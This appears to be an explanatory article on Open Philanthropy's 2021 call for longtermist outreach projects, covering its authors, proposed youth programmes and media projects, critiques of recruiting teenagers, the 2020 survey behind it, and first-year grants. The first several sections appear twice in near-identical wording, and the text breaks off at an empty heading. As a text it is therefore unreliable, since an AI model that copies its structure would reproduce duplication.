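# Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals on longtermist outreach projects

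## What did the 2021 call ask for, and who was behind it?

In its 2021 request for proposals on longtermist outreach, Open Philanthropy invited people to apply for money to start summer schools, scholarships, podcasts, magazines and similar projects. These projects were meant to draw capable newcomers into work on the long-term future, including the risks of advanced AI. The foundation published the call on 16 July 2021 and replaced it with two new programmes in 2024.

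Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with given resources and then do it. Fortune (2025) names the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord as the movement's founders. Many people in EA believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. This view leads many of them to work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm from events such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. Open Philanthropy did not write the call for people in EA who work on global poverty or animal welfare instead.

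### The team and the authors

The call came from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. The team made grants to enlarge and support the pool of people who could work directly on AI or pandemics, but did no such work itself. In March 2022, Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that she had taken over the area from Nick Beckstead in early 2019. By the time she wrote, her colleagues were Bastian Stern, Eli Rose and Asya Bergal, who had joined in 2021. The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. Those sums cover all of its grants, and the first two years predate the call.

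Zabel thought that most longtermist projects were short of suitable people rather than money. She had also come to think that her team spent too much time evaluating grants and too little creating new things to fund. Open calls were one way to correct that. They were a departure for Open Philanthropy, which told prospective applicants that it "almost never" funded unsolicited proposals and found most of its grantees through its own searching and networking.

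Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel set out what the team wanted in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (2021). Eli Rose reported on the first year and renewed the invitation in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* (2022), attributing the original call to "my coworkers Claire Zabel and Asya Bergal". Readers sometimes credit the original to Rose, probably because Rose became the call's public face in 2022. Rose also wrote up the survey behind the call and, with Bergal, announced one of the programmes that replaced it.

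### Programmes for young people

Bergal and Zabel wanted two kinds of project. One was programmes for people aged 15 to 25 who seemed especially likely to be able to improve the long-term future: camps, scholarships, fellowships, seminars, conferences, workshops and retreats. They had in mind people unusually gifted in science and mathematics, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking or debate. The programmes were to cover EA, longtermism, global catastrophic risks or "rationality" (training in reasoning clearly and handling uncertainty), and to connect participants with people already working on these problems.

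Several programmes that Open Philanthropy already supported served as models. SPARC and ESPR are summer programmes for mathematically talented teenagers, in the United States and Europe respectively, and Stanford and Oxford each had a summer research programme. Open Philanthropy thought there was room for many more. It preferred programmes that could eventually reach hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year, that served people with few other ways into longtermist circles, and whose staff knew how to introduce young people to new ideas while respecting their intellectual autonomy. It advised founders without a track record to start with a small pilot.

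The call included five invented examples of such programmes. Bergal and Zabel warned that none would be likely to work exactly as written, but the details show what they were imagining:

- A free two-week summer school in Oxford would teach longtermist ideas to high-school students, whom the organisers might select by Olympiad participation or test scores. Oxford appealed partly because many longtermists lived there and could teach, and partly because teenagers would enjoy a paid trip there.
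- A one-week summer programme on EA in Berkeley would come with a $20,000 merit scholarship for undergraduates. Because that much money could attract people who cared only about the money, applicants would write an essay and sit an interview.
- A monthly four-day workshop would teach probability, estimation and the study of cognitive biases. It would overlap heavily with SPARC but take more people.
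- A monthly workshop on AI safety would introduce computer science undergraduates to the field's existing work.

The fifth was an autumn talk at top universities about careers in defending against biological catastrophes, for final-year students with fresh memories of COVID-19.

Open Philanthropy's case for reaching people when they are young was based on a guess that people with fewer commitments take up new ideas more easily, and on a survey it had run in 2020.

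### Wide distribution of good content

The other kind of project was meant to present careful material on the same subjects to large audiences. Bergal and Zabel listed podcasts, YouTube channels, online courses, magazines, blogs and books, including fiction. They cited the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and Robert Miles's YouTube channel on AI alignment as existing examples of what they wanted. They also encouraged projects in major languages other than English, especially by native speakers.

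Original writing was not required. They thought many applicants might achieve more per unit of effort by spreading existing work with a strong record than by creating something new, and three of their five examples in this category could do that. One was targeted advertising for episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in collaboration with its makers. Another was a website that would send free books to anyone with a university email address. They also suggested paying for collaborations with well-known YouTube creators, starting a magazine on technologies that could transform civilisation, and building an open online course on existing AI safety work.

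AI was a prominent subject of the call, but not the main one. Two of the ten invented examples, the undergraduate workshop and the online course, were solely about AI. AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, was listed first among the careers that recruits might eventually enter. The other careers were technical and policy work on the dangers of synthetic biology, senior posts in national security, and writing and speaking about these ideas. Open Philanthropy later reworded its page for the call to put global catastrophic risks ahead of the long-term future in general.

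### Terms for applicants

Applicants first sent a short pre-proposal, which Rose later described as mainly a project description of under 750 words, and the team asked for more only if it was interested. People who were unsure whether they wanted to found anything could ask for money to explore an idea, and the team was willing to fund up to three months of full-time development. Bergal and Zabel also encouraged plans that would need millions of dollars a year. People without a project could sign up as collaborators, and the team would try to match them with project leaders.

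The team aimed to answer everyone within two months. Applicants could also choose to share their application with two smaller grantmakers that had expressed interest, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. There was no fixed deadline. The team planned to keep the form open until it decided that the programme was not worth running or that it had funded enough, and promised at least a month's notice before closing.

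When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy would spend per year, Bergal answered in the comments that there was "no set maximum" and that she expected the limit to be the number of promising applications, not the cost.

### The dangers the authors saw

Bergal and Zabel called work with young people a "sensitive area" and said that such programmes could do harm by putting participants in settings where they might have bad experiences. They also worried that presenting content carelessly or inaccurately would alienate people who might otherwise have been sympathetic, and that some projects would carry political and social risks in particular countries.

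In both cases, Open Philanthropy relied on voluntary consultation as a safeguard. In the copy of the call on the forum LessWrong, applicants could write to Nicole Ross at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA community. A later version directs questions about young people to the centre's community health team. The published terms did not require a safeguarding plan, even for residential programmes that would take 15-year-olds, though Open Philanthropy may have asked about safeguarding at the second stage.

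In September 2020 Buck Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* argued for more recruiting of teenagers and mentioned the possibility of abuse in a single line at the end. Matthew van der Merwe replied that ESPR had already failed on this point. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped run the camp, had let a man assist there who was later credibly accused of serious abuse. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. Other staff intervened, and by then the student had decided not to go. The Center said it did not believe that any student came to harm, but van der Merwe called the episode "a terrible track record" and wanted strong assurance that organisers had learned from it before the work expanded. Ten months later the call named ESPR as a model and did not mention the episode.

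### Objections to recruiting the elite and the young

Adam Steinberg made the most direct criticism of the call itself in a November 2021 comment. He read it as aimed at students bound for university, either those at elite schools or elite students at other schools. He pointed out that people heading for other white-collar or blue-collar jobs would also vote, give and volunteer, and that charities need staff at many levels. Bergal and Zabel did not reply to him in the thread.

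I think his reading is fair.

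## What did the 2021 call ask for, and who was behind it?

Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals on longtermist outreach invited people to apply for funding to start summer schools, scholarships, podcasts, magazines and similar projects. The foundation wanted these projects to draw capable newcomers into work on the long-term future, including work on the risks of advanced AI. It published the call on 16 July 2021 and replaced it with two new programmes in 2024.

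Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a US grantmaker started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and to act on it. Fortune (2025) names the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord as the movement's founders. Many people in EA hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists therefore work on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. Other people in EA work on global poverty or animal welfare, but the call was not aimed at that work.

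### The team and the authors

The call came from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team, which made grants to increase and support the pool of people who could work directly on AI or pandemics, rather than doing that work itself. Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (March 2022) that she had taken over the area from Nick Beckstead in early 2019. Her colleagues by then were Bastian Stern, Eli Rose and Asya Bergal, who had joined in 2021. Across all its grants, the team committed about $17 million in 2019 and $26 million in 2020, before the call, and $60 million in 2021.

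Zabel thought that a lack of suitable people was holding back most longtermist projects. She had also come to think that her team should spend less time evaluating grants and more time creating new things to fund. Open calls were one way to do that, but they were an exception for Open Philanthropy, which told prospective applicants that it "almost never" funded unsolicited proposals and expected to find most of its grants through its own searching and networking.

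Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel (2021) set out what the team wanted in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*. Eli Rose (2022) reported on the first year and renewed the invitation in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, which attributes the original call to "my coworkers Claire Zabel and Asya Bergal". Readers sometimes credit the call to Rose, who wrote up the survey behind it and spoke for it in public a year later. Rose and Bergal later wrote the announcement for one of the programmes that replaced the call.

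### Programmes for young people

Bergal and Zabel wanted two kinds of project. One consisted of camps, scholarships, fellowships, seminars, conferences, workshops and retreats for people aged 15 to 25 who seemed especially able to improve the long-term future. They had in mind people unusually gifted in science and mathematics, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking or debate. The programmes would cover EA, longtermism, global catastrophic risks or "rationality" (training in reasoning clearly and handling uncertainty), and would connect participants with people already working on these problems.

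Open Philanthropy already supported several programmes of this sort, including SPARC and ESPR, which are summer camps for teenagers with a talent for science and mathematics. It thought there was room for many more. It especially encouraged programmes that could reach hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year, that served people with few other ways into these circles, or that employed staff who knew how to introduce young people to new ideas while respecting their intellectual autonomy. Founders without much track record would probably have to start with a small pilot.

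The call included five invented examples of such programmes. Bergal and Zabel warned that these were unlikely to work exactly as written, but the details show what they were imagining:

- A free two-week summer school in Oxford would teach longtermist ideas to high-school students, whom the organisers might select by Olympiad participation or test scores. Oxford appealed partly because many longtermists lived there and could teach, and partly because teenagers would enjoy the trip.
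- A one-week summer programme on EA in Berkeley would come with a $20,000 merit scholarship for undergraduates. Because that much money could attract people who wanted nothing else, applicants would write an essay and sit an interview.
- A monthly four-day workshop would teach probability, estimation and the study of cognitive biases. It could overlap heavily with SPARC but take more people.
- A monthly workshop on AI safety would introduce computer science undergraduates to the field's existing work.

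The fifth was an autumn careers talk at top universities on defence against biological catastrophes, for final-year students who had COVID-19 fresh in memory.

The foundation based its case for reaching people young on a guess that those with fewer commitments take up new ideas more easily, and on a survey it ran in 2020.

### Wide distribution of good content

The other kind of project would present careful material about the same subjects to large audiences. Bergal and Zabel listed podcasts, YouTube channels, online courses, magazines, blogs and books, including fiction. They cited the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, and Robert Miles's YouTube channel on AI alignment as existing examples. They also encouraged projects in major languages other than English, especially by native speakers.

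Applicants did not have to create anything new. Open Philanthropy thought many of them might achieve more per unit of effort by spreading existing work with a strong record, and two of the call's five hypothetical examples did only that. One was targeted advertising for episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in collaboration with its makers, and the other was a website that would send free books to anyone with a .edu email address. The remaining three were collaborations with well-known YouTube creators, a magazine on technologies that could transform civilisation, and an open online course on existing AI safety work.

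AI was a prominent subject of the call but not the main one. Two of the ten invented examples, the undergraduate workshop and the online course, were solely about AI. AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, came first in a list of careers that recruits might eventually enter. The others were technical and policy work on the dangers of synthetic biology, senior posts in national security, and writing and speaking about these ideas. Open Philanthropy later reworded its page for the call to give global catastrophic risks more prominence.

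### Terms for applicants

Applicants first sent a short pre-proposal, which Rose later described as mainly a project description of under 750 words, and the team asked for more only if it was interested. People who were unsure whether they wanted to found anything could ask for money to explore an idea, and the team was willing to pay for three months of full-time development. Bergal and Zabel also encouraged plans that would need millions of dollars a year. People without a project could sign up as collaborators, and the team would try to match them with project leaders.

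The team aimed to answer every applicant within two months. Applicants could also have their form sent to two other grantmakers that had expressed interest, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. There was no deadline. The form would stay open until the team decided that the programme was not worth running or that it had funded enough, and the team promised at least a month's notice before closing it.

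When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy would spend per year, Bergal replied in the comments that there was "no set maximum" and that she expected the number of promising applications, not the cost, to be the limit.

### The dangers the authors saw

Bergal and Zabel called work with young people a "sensitive area" and said such programmes could do harm by putting participants in settings where they might have bad experiences. They also worried that careless or inaccurate presentation of the content would alienate people who might otherwise have been sympathetic, and that some projects would carry political and social risks in particular countries.

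In both cases, Open Philanthropy's safeguard was to offer applicants advice. In the copy of the call on the forum LessWrong, applicants could write to Nicole Ross at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the EA community; another version directs questions about young people to that organisation's community health team. Applicants did not have to consult anyone, and the published terms did not require a safeguarding plan, even for residential programmes that would take 15-year-olds, though Open Philanthropy may have asked about safeguarding at the second stage.

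In September 2020, Buck Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* argued for recruiting more teenagers and mentioned the possibility of abuse in a single line at the end. Matthew van der Merwe replied that ESPR had already failed on this point. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped run the camp, had let a man assist there who was later credibly accused of serious abuse. He invited a student who was a minor to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. Other staff intervened, and by then the student had already decided not to go. The Center said it did not believe that any student was harmed, but van der Merwe called this "a terrible track record" and wanted strong assurance that organisers had learned from it before anyone took the work further. Ten months later, the call named ESPR as an example to follow and did not mention the episode.

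### Objections to recruiting the elite and the young

Adam Steinberg criticised the call in a November 2021 comment. He read it as aimed at university-bound students, either those at elite schools or elite students at other schools. He pointed out that people heading for other white-collar or blue-collar jobs would also vote, donate and volunteer, and that charities need staff at many levels. Bergal and Zabel did not answer him in the thread.

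His reading is fair, since Bergal and Zabel suggested selecting by Olympiads, test scores and competitive awards, and their interest in people with few ways into the field was about access rather than ability. Whether this is a fault depends on the call's purpose. Bergal and Zabel wanted a larger pool of talent for longtermist work. Someone filling posts in alignment research has reason to be selective, while someone who wants the general public to take catastrophic risks seriously has reason to look much wider, as Steinberg did.

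The dispute about age predated the call. Shlegeris, who credited several of his points to Zabel, thought that earlier attempts in high schools had failed because they gave short talks to unselected pupils, an approach that would have failed with university students too. He conceded that recruiting in high school means a longer wait for results. A high-school freshman is four years younger than a college freshman, so at a discount rate of 10% a year, the younger recruit is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much. Recruiting in high school would therefore have to be about a third cheaper to break even. Shlegeris thought a 35% saving was plausible but gave no cost estimates.

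Peter Hurford doubted that pupils would stay interested through four years of college. He added that good students tend to want authority figures to like them, so they may enthusiastically endorse views they do not hold strongly, which would make a programme look more successful than it was. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours preferred outreach at top universities, where it had already succeeded, and noted that the most engaged respondents to a survey of the EA community had first heard of EA at a median age of 22. He also reported, mistakenly, that people who got involved at 18 were no more engaged than those who did so at 40. Eli Rose found the error by re-examining the data, and in June 2021, a month before the call, Todd withdrew the claim and called the correction "an update in favour of outreach to young people". David Moss, who had run the analysis, found that engagement peaked among those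 who joined at 20, and that those who joined at 17 were about as engaged as those who joined at 22 or 23. These figures give little reason to avoid older teenagers, but they measure engagement only among people who stayed, and cannot show what a programme caused.

Some of the objections were ethical. Shlegeris had listed as an advantage of younger people that they have "lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting", which is close to what worried his critics. Neel Nanda, who first attended ESPR at 17 and thought it had greatly helped him, still found outreach to school pupils more questionable than outreach to students, because pupils are more impressionable. One commenter answered that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, and Linch, another forum member, replied that EA's values are more totalising than most of the alternatives. *The Road You Might Want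 To Take* warns that in programmes for under-18s, a "passive prescriptivism" can overtake a participant's worldview. *Pitfalls to consider when community-building with young people* adds that those who join young may stay because leaving is hard.

The argument continued in 2024. Joey (2024), in *Joey's Quick takes*, wrote that outreach to anyone under 20 made him "cringe" because it felt like targeting the naive and because recruits had years to drift away, though he admitted that he would have benefited from hearing about EA as a teenager. Jamie Harris, who had worked on such programmes, pointed to tens of thousands of applications as a sign of demand, and Larks observed that 19-year-olds are legally adults and that other movements reach much younger children. Moss found Joey's two reasons inconclusive and raised a different one, that many people reached at school might have joined at university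 anyway, in which case the programme makes little difference. He thought that researchers could test this fairly easily and regretted that so few had tried.

Others objected to the focus on students as well as schoolchildren. *The mistakes of focusing on student outreach in EA* argues that the movement has too few experienced people to mentor newcomers, and that concentrating on students may be wrong even if they are ten times as likely as professionals to get involved. Commenters replied that students can still change fields, which a 40-year-old biologist can rarely do, and that most projects need only a few senior managers.

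People outside the movement criticized the cause as much as the recruits. In July 2023, Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku described how students were recruited to AI safety, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked" from harms AI already causes, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that those harms deserve a robust response and have the same root as the larger risks, since in both cases AI systems fail to behave as their makers intended.

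Tiku also wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a talent pipeline, and that student leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year. The student payments came from a separate fellowship, not the 2021 call. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy, commenting under Lizka (2023), *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, said that the half billion was roughly the foundation's total spending on AI over eight years, and that under 5% of it (less than $25 million) had gone to student groups, courses and the like. The $80,000 was the maximum for someone organising full-time in an expensive city, and most organisers received much less.

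## What evidence did Open Philanthropy have that outreach would work?

The main published evidence behind the call was a survey of people who were already doing longtermist work or thinking about it. Open Philanthropy ran the survey between September and November 2020. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it was meant to inform the team's grants for supporting such people and increasing their number, so its purpose was broader than the call. Bergal and Zabel cited the results in July 2021 to support both the youth programmes and the media projects they wanted, and Rose published a longer account that August.

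The survey is good evidence of how some promising people entered the field, but much weaker evidence that a new summer school or magazine would bring in more.

### Who answered

Rose and Zabel began by asking advisers who were well connected in technical AI safety, biosecurity, EA community-building and related fields to recommend people. As a loose standard, advisers were to name people they would personally spend at least a few hours a year helping, and whose work they valued enough to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than lose that person from the field. Because the team wanted to learn about recent influences, it asked for people whose prospects had come to look much better since mid-2017. Zabel then adjusted the list using her own judgement and the opinions of colleagues and a few other advisers.

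Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 (nearly 90%) answered. It offered each of them $200, paid to them or to a charity of their choice. Rose had told them to expect two hours of questions, and later guessed that most had needed about three.

The respondents were an unusual group. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reported that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. About two-thirds had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They were also far more engaged with EA than respondents to that year's EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the community.

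### How the team scored influences

Rose measured influence in four ways. Respondents first described, without seeing a list, what had most increased the good they expected to do, then chose their top four factors. Rose counted how often each organisation, author or person appeared among those choices, and how many respondents mentioned it anywhere in that part of the survey.

Respondents then rated how much each item on a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. Those three choices gave one measure and the ratings gave another, which Rose called impact points. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the equivalent answers about hindrance subtracted the same amounts.

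The team also weighted each respondent by its best guess at the altruistic value of that person's career from a longtermist point of view. One adviser read a summary of each person's CV and plans and proposed weights for all 217. Other advisers gave their own figures where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results. If the people who credit a podcast make up 10% of respondents but hold 30% of the total weight, the podcast's weighted figure is 30%.

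Weighted results therefore depend on the team's opinion of respondents as well as on what respondents said. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger. Open Philanthropy found that OpenAI did far better on the weighted measures than the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Rose admitted that ranking careers this way "felt weird and risky", and that the team would already have changed some of the weights. But leaving out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, about whom the team tended to know least, made little difference to the main results.

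### Age, student groups and books

The results on age mattered most for programmes aimed at young people. Open Philanthropy found that respondents had first encountered EA or related ideas at a median age of 20, and 27% had encountered them by 18. Bergal and Zabel pointed out that few outreach projects were aimed at people that young. When the team asked respondents what age would have been best, the average answer was 16. Many wished they had known about EA before choosing what to study, and only five would have preferred to hear of it later.

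The figure of 16 is approximate because respondents answered in their own words and Open Philanthropy converted their answers to numbers. It counted "in high school" as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12. The average also includes zeros from three people who said birth would have been best. This imprecision matters little if 16 is taken to mean "some time in high school".

Rose thought a bigger problem was that committed people may want to present themselves as natural recruits, or may misremember their younger selves as more like their present selves. Even after allowing for both, Rose became more optimistic about outreach in high schools. But these respondents had all found the ideas eventually, so reaching them at 16 might have improved their choice of degree and given them a head start without adding anyone to the field.

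The results for student groups were further evidence that outreach would work. Of the impact points that respondents gave to EA groups of all kinds, 64% went to university groups, or 76% after weighting, which Bergal and Zabel reported as 65 to 75%. EA groups as a whole came first or level with 80,000 Hours on the weighted measures when respondents answered without a list, but fourth or seventh when they were given one.

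Bergal and Zabel concluded that good opportunities for university students are promising in general, which goes some way beyond the data. Open Philanthropy found that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had 44% of the points for groups, or 53% after weighting, and success at four famous universities may not carry over to others. Many respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited, and running a student society for two years is very different from attending a one-week course.

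The case for spreading content relied on three authors. On one measure, the writings of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about existential risk and advanced AI, had 68% as much impact as the top organisation and 75% as much as the runner-up. Peter Singer, the moral philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, were also among the ten largest influences on several measures. These results are a good argument for giving away more copies of books by Bostrom or Singer, but they provide little evidence about whether a new magazine would succeed, because nobody surveyed the readers of all the books and blogs that had no such effect.

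Bergal and Zabel also quoted respondents' advice on how to attract people like themselves. A tenth of the 126 people who answered that question suggested starting younger, particularly in high school. Rose thought the advice was very diverse and that no single idea stood out.

The call did not mention that respondents were more likely to report bad feelings or bad effects from organisations and writings associated with the rationality movement than from others on the list, although some of these had also done a lot of good on balance. It nevertheless proposed a monthly rationality workshop for young people. Even Shlegeris had written that rationality material "seems to sometimes really mess people up", a worry he did not have about EA.

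### A flatter spread than the team expected

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. The results made them doubt this. The best influences on the list received about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none received more than 10% of the total.

If one or two organisations had been responsible for nearly everything, the obvious choice would have been to give them more money. A more even spread makes it more reasonable to invite many new projects, though Bergal and Zabel did not make this argument in the request for proposals.

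The scoring may account for some of the flatness. Nobody could give an influence more than 10 points, so a book that changed someone's life could score at most ten times as much as a blog that had slightly helped. The other three measures counted mentions or choices, which also hides how large each effect was. The team had also chosen the 34 influences largely because it expected them to matter, so a new project with an untested founder could easily do much worse than any of them.

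### What a survey of successes leaves out

The survey's most serious limitation is that it reached almost nobody who had lost interest. Rose acknowledged this, describing the results as "primarily data about success stories". Someone who went to a summer camp, disliked it and chose an unrelated career would not have received an invitation. The survey therefore cannot show what fraction of a programme's participants went on to longtermist work, or how many the programme put off.

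It also has no figures for cost per recruit, and the team did not adjust its list of top influences for size or cost. Programmes with very different success rates and costs can therefore get the same score. Suppose that a summer camp takes 50 students and costs $250,000, while a lecture tour reaches 10,000 students and costs $5 million. Five people from each go on to promising careers, take the survey and say that the programme "helped a lot". Both programmes score 50 impact points, although the camp succeeded with one student in ten, at $50,000 per success, and the tour with one in 2,000, at $1 million per success. The tour would still score 50 if it had also put 500 students off the subject.

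Counting only the people who would not have found the field otherwise could change the comparison again. If four of the camp's five successes would have found the field anyway, the camp spent $250,000 to add one person. The survey asked respondents whether something else might have had the same effect on them, but none of the four measures adjusted for their answers.

Results were less encouraging for a real programme that counted everyone it reached. Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) ran workshops on EA ideas in 2018, mostly at high schools around Vancouver. Baxter Bullock and Catherine Low reported in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* that SHIC had reached 2,580 participants, that teachers were enthusiastic, and that students' questionnaire answers shifted slightly in the intended direction. SHIC then sent 508 invitations to an advanced workshop. Seventeen students expressed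 interest and five came. SHIC might have looked like a success if a later survey had found only those five.

Bergal and Zabel knew about results like these but, like Shlegeris, thought they had little bearing on programmes that select their participants carefully. The distinction is fair, and Bullock and Low still thought that outreach in schools could work. They suspected that email was a poor way to reach teenagers and that many students were too busy. But discounting SHIC as evidence against school programmes does not provide evidence that selective ones work.

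The public evidence on selective camps was mostly anecdotal. In the comments on Shlegeris's post, Ryan Carey could not think of anyone in the UK or EU who had attended SPARC, its European counterpart or SHIC and was now working full-time on EA, which suggested to him that fewer than 1% of participants went on to do such work. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that at least a couple of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had attended one of these programmes. Jan Kulveit added that the European camp had started only in 2016, so most of its participants were probably still studying. Another commenter, who had looked at similar programmes, was excited about the careers of one in three participants, but had been under some pressure to reach an optimistic answer and did not know how much the programmes had contributed. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because Carey was counting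 full-time jobs and the other commenter was judging promise, but neither is a strong basis for planning a budget.

### Old influences and interested judges

The survey also reflected changes only after a delay. Respondents had typically first heard of the ideas in 2015, even though the team had asked for people who had come to its advisers' attention since 2017. Rose estimated that people usually took two to four years after first hearing the ideas to become well enough known for an adviser to recommend them. Most of the influences in the survey therefore dated from 2015 to 2018.

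The survey probably undervalued podcasts, which were among the media the call wanted. Only about 2% of its respondents had first encountered the ideas through a podcast, compared with about 7% in the 2020 EA Survey. Rose attributed the gap to the shortage of recent arrivals among the respondents, since many people had discovered EA through podcasts in 2020 itself. The survey's errors therefore did not all favour the call.

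Some of the advisers who chose respondents worked at organisations on the list, and leaders of several listed organisations commented on the survey's design. Open Philanthropy was also on the list and could see who had given which answers. It came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, partly because respondents might have been crediting it for grants to other organisations. Rose also suspected that people asked about a named organisation sometimes answer whether they like it rather than whether it helped them. 80,000 Hours, university groups and Bostrom's work did well on several measures, which is some reassurance, but all four measures relied on the same people's memories.

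### What the results could support

The team treated the survey results, alongside other evidence, as "inputs into our models" about what was having an impact. Rose recommended giving the four measures about equal weight because none was clearly best. Bergal and Zabel drew on their guess about how open young people are and on conversations with promising longtermists, many of whom had changed direction because of a particular book or video.

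Used this way, the survey is valuable because people of the kind the team wanted were rare, and the respondents were a substantial fraction of those it could have asked. Even five respondents crediting the same book or student group would be useful information for a grantmaker. The results are a reasonable basis for giving away books with a strong record, helping student groups at universities where few respondents had come through such a group, and paying for small trials with older teenagers. Deciding whether to expand a trial would require different information, which its organisers could get only by following everyone who attended, including those who lost interest.

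## Which projects were funded, and what became of them?

In the call's first 13 months, Open Philanthropy received 94 applications and funded 25 of them for a total of more than $5 million. Rose published these figures on 17 August 2022 while renewing the invitation, and no later statistics appear to be public.

Rose named five recipients. One, the magazine *Asterisk*, is still publishing in 2026. An essay contest ran for several years and may have ended, and a camp for debaters left almost no public record. Two groups translated texts, and the organiser of one had doubts about the results. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a list of the other 20 or so projects, and its grant pages for the five do not mention the request for proposals, so the rest are hard to identify.

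### The first year in numbers

| Outcome by August 2022 | Applications | Share of the 70 relevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 25 | 36% |
| Rejected | 28 | 40% |
| Referred to the EA Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund | 15 | 21% |
| Still under evaluation | 1 | 1% |
| Withdrawn, as far as Rose knew | 1 | 1% |
| Unrelated to EA or longtermism | about 24 | |

The post's introduction gives 93 applications instead of 94. The team funded 27% of all applications, 36% of the relevant ones, and 47% of the 53 proposals that it either funded or rejected itself. Rose did not report how many of the 15 referred applicants got money from the other two funds, so the call may have helped more than 25 projects find funding.

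The average grant was a little over $200,000, but a typical one was probably smaller. *Asterisk* received $730,000. Together, the magazine, the essay contest and the debate camp received about $1.25 million, which leaves an average of roughly $170,000 for the other 22 grants. Some of those may have been short grants for exploring an idea. Rose gave no breakdown by size or type, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to programmes for young people and how much to media.

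The call was a small part of the team's giving. Its $5 million is about 8% of the $60 million the team committed in 2021, but that figure overstates the call's share, because the 13 months included more than half of 2022. By March 2022 the team had committed over $65 million that year, according to Claire Zabel, who cautioned that a few unusually large grants had pushed up the total. If half of the 2021 money went out after the call opened, the team committed at least $95 million over the period, and the call's share was around 5%. The rest went to established organisations such as 80,000 Hours and to other open programmes, including undergraduate scholarships and grants for developing university courses. Any success of the team's grants as a whole is therefore weak evidence that this call succeeded.

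### A shortage of good applications

Rose wrote that the number and quality of applications, rather than money, limited the programme, and that this would remain true for the foreseeable future. If so, the team could have funded another good proposal without taking money from other applicants, and it turned down 28 relevant proposals because it did not think they were worth funding. It received only 70 relevant applications in 13 months, or between five and six a month, although the call had welcomed plans costing millions of dollars a year.

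Staff time was probably a limit too. Zabel had written in March that the number of grantmakers restricted how much money her team could direct. In the same month as Rose's update, Rose and Waldmann (2022) warned in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* that they might turn away people who would do well with guidance, because the team had no time to provide it. This was about a separate programme for translators, but the same small team handled both. Some of the weak proposals for outreach projects might have become good ones with more help.

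Rose's post also covered a wider range of projects than the original. AI safety had been the subject of two of Bergal and Zabel's ten invented examples. Rose gave it its own category, for projects that would lead more suitable people to do research on it. Rose's model for these projects was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that EA Cambridge ran. Rose also invited similar projects for other longtermist causes, and referred organisers of university AI safety groups to a separate fellowship.

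Rose also wanted projects that would make EA ideas more accessible outside the movement's existing centres, especially outside the English-speaking West. Zabel had explained why in March. She expected diminishing returns from more recruiting in the places that already had the most of it. She had also argued for more work on rationality, because she worried that newcomers were adopting EA beliefs without being able to evaluate or criticise them. Rose's list included retreats and writing on rationality.

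Personal outreach was no longer aimed only at young people. When Yonatan Cale asked about mid-career professionals in technology, Rose replied that some projects in that area sounded good, depending on the details. The post still listed programmes for people of high-school age and up first.

Rose chose the examples to show variety and said they were not a representative sample. They may also have been among the more presentable of the funded projects.

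### The Eon Essay Contest

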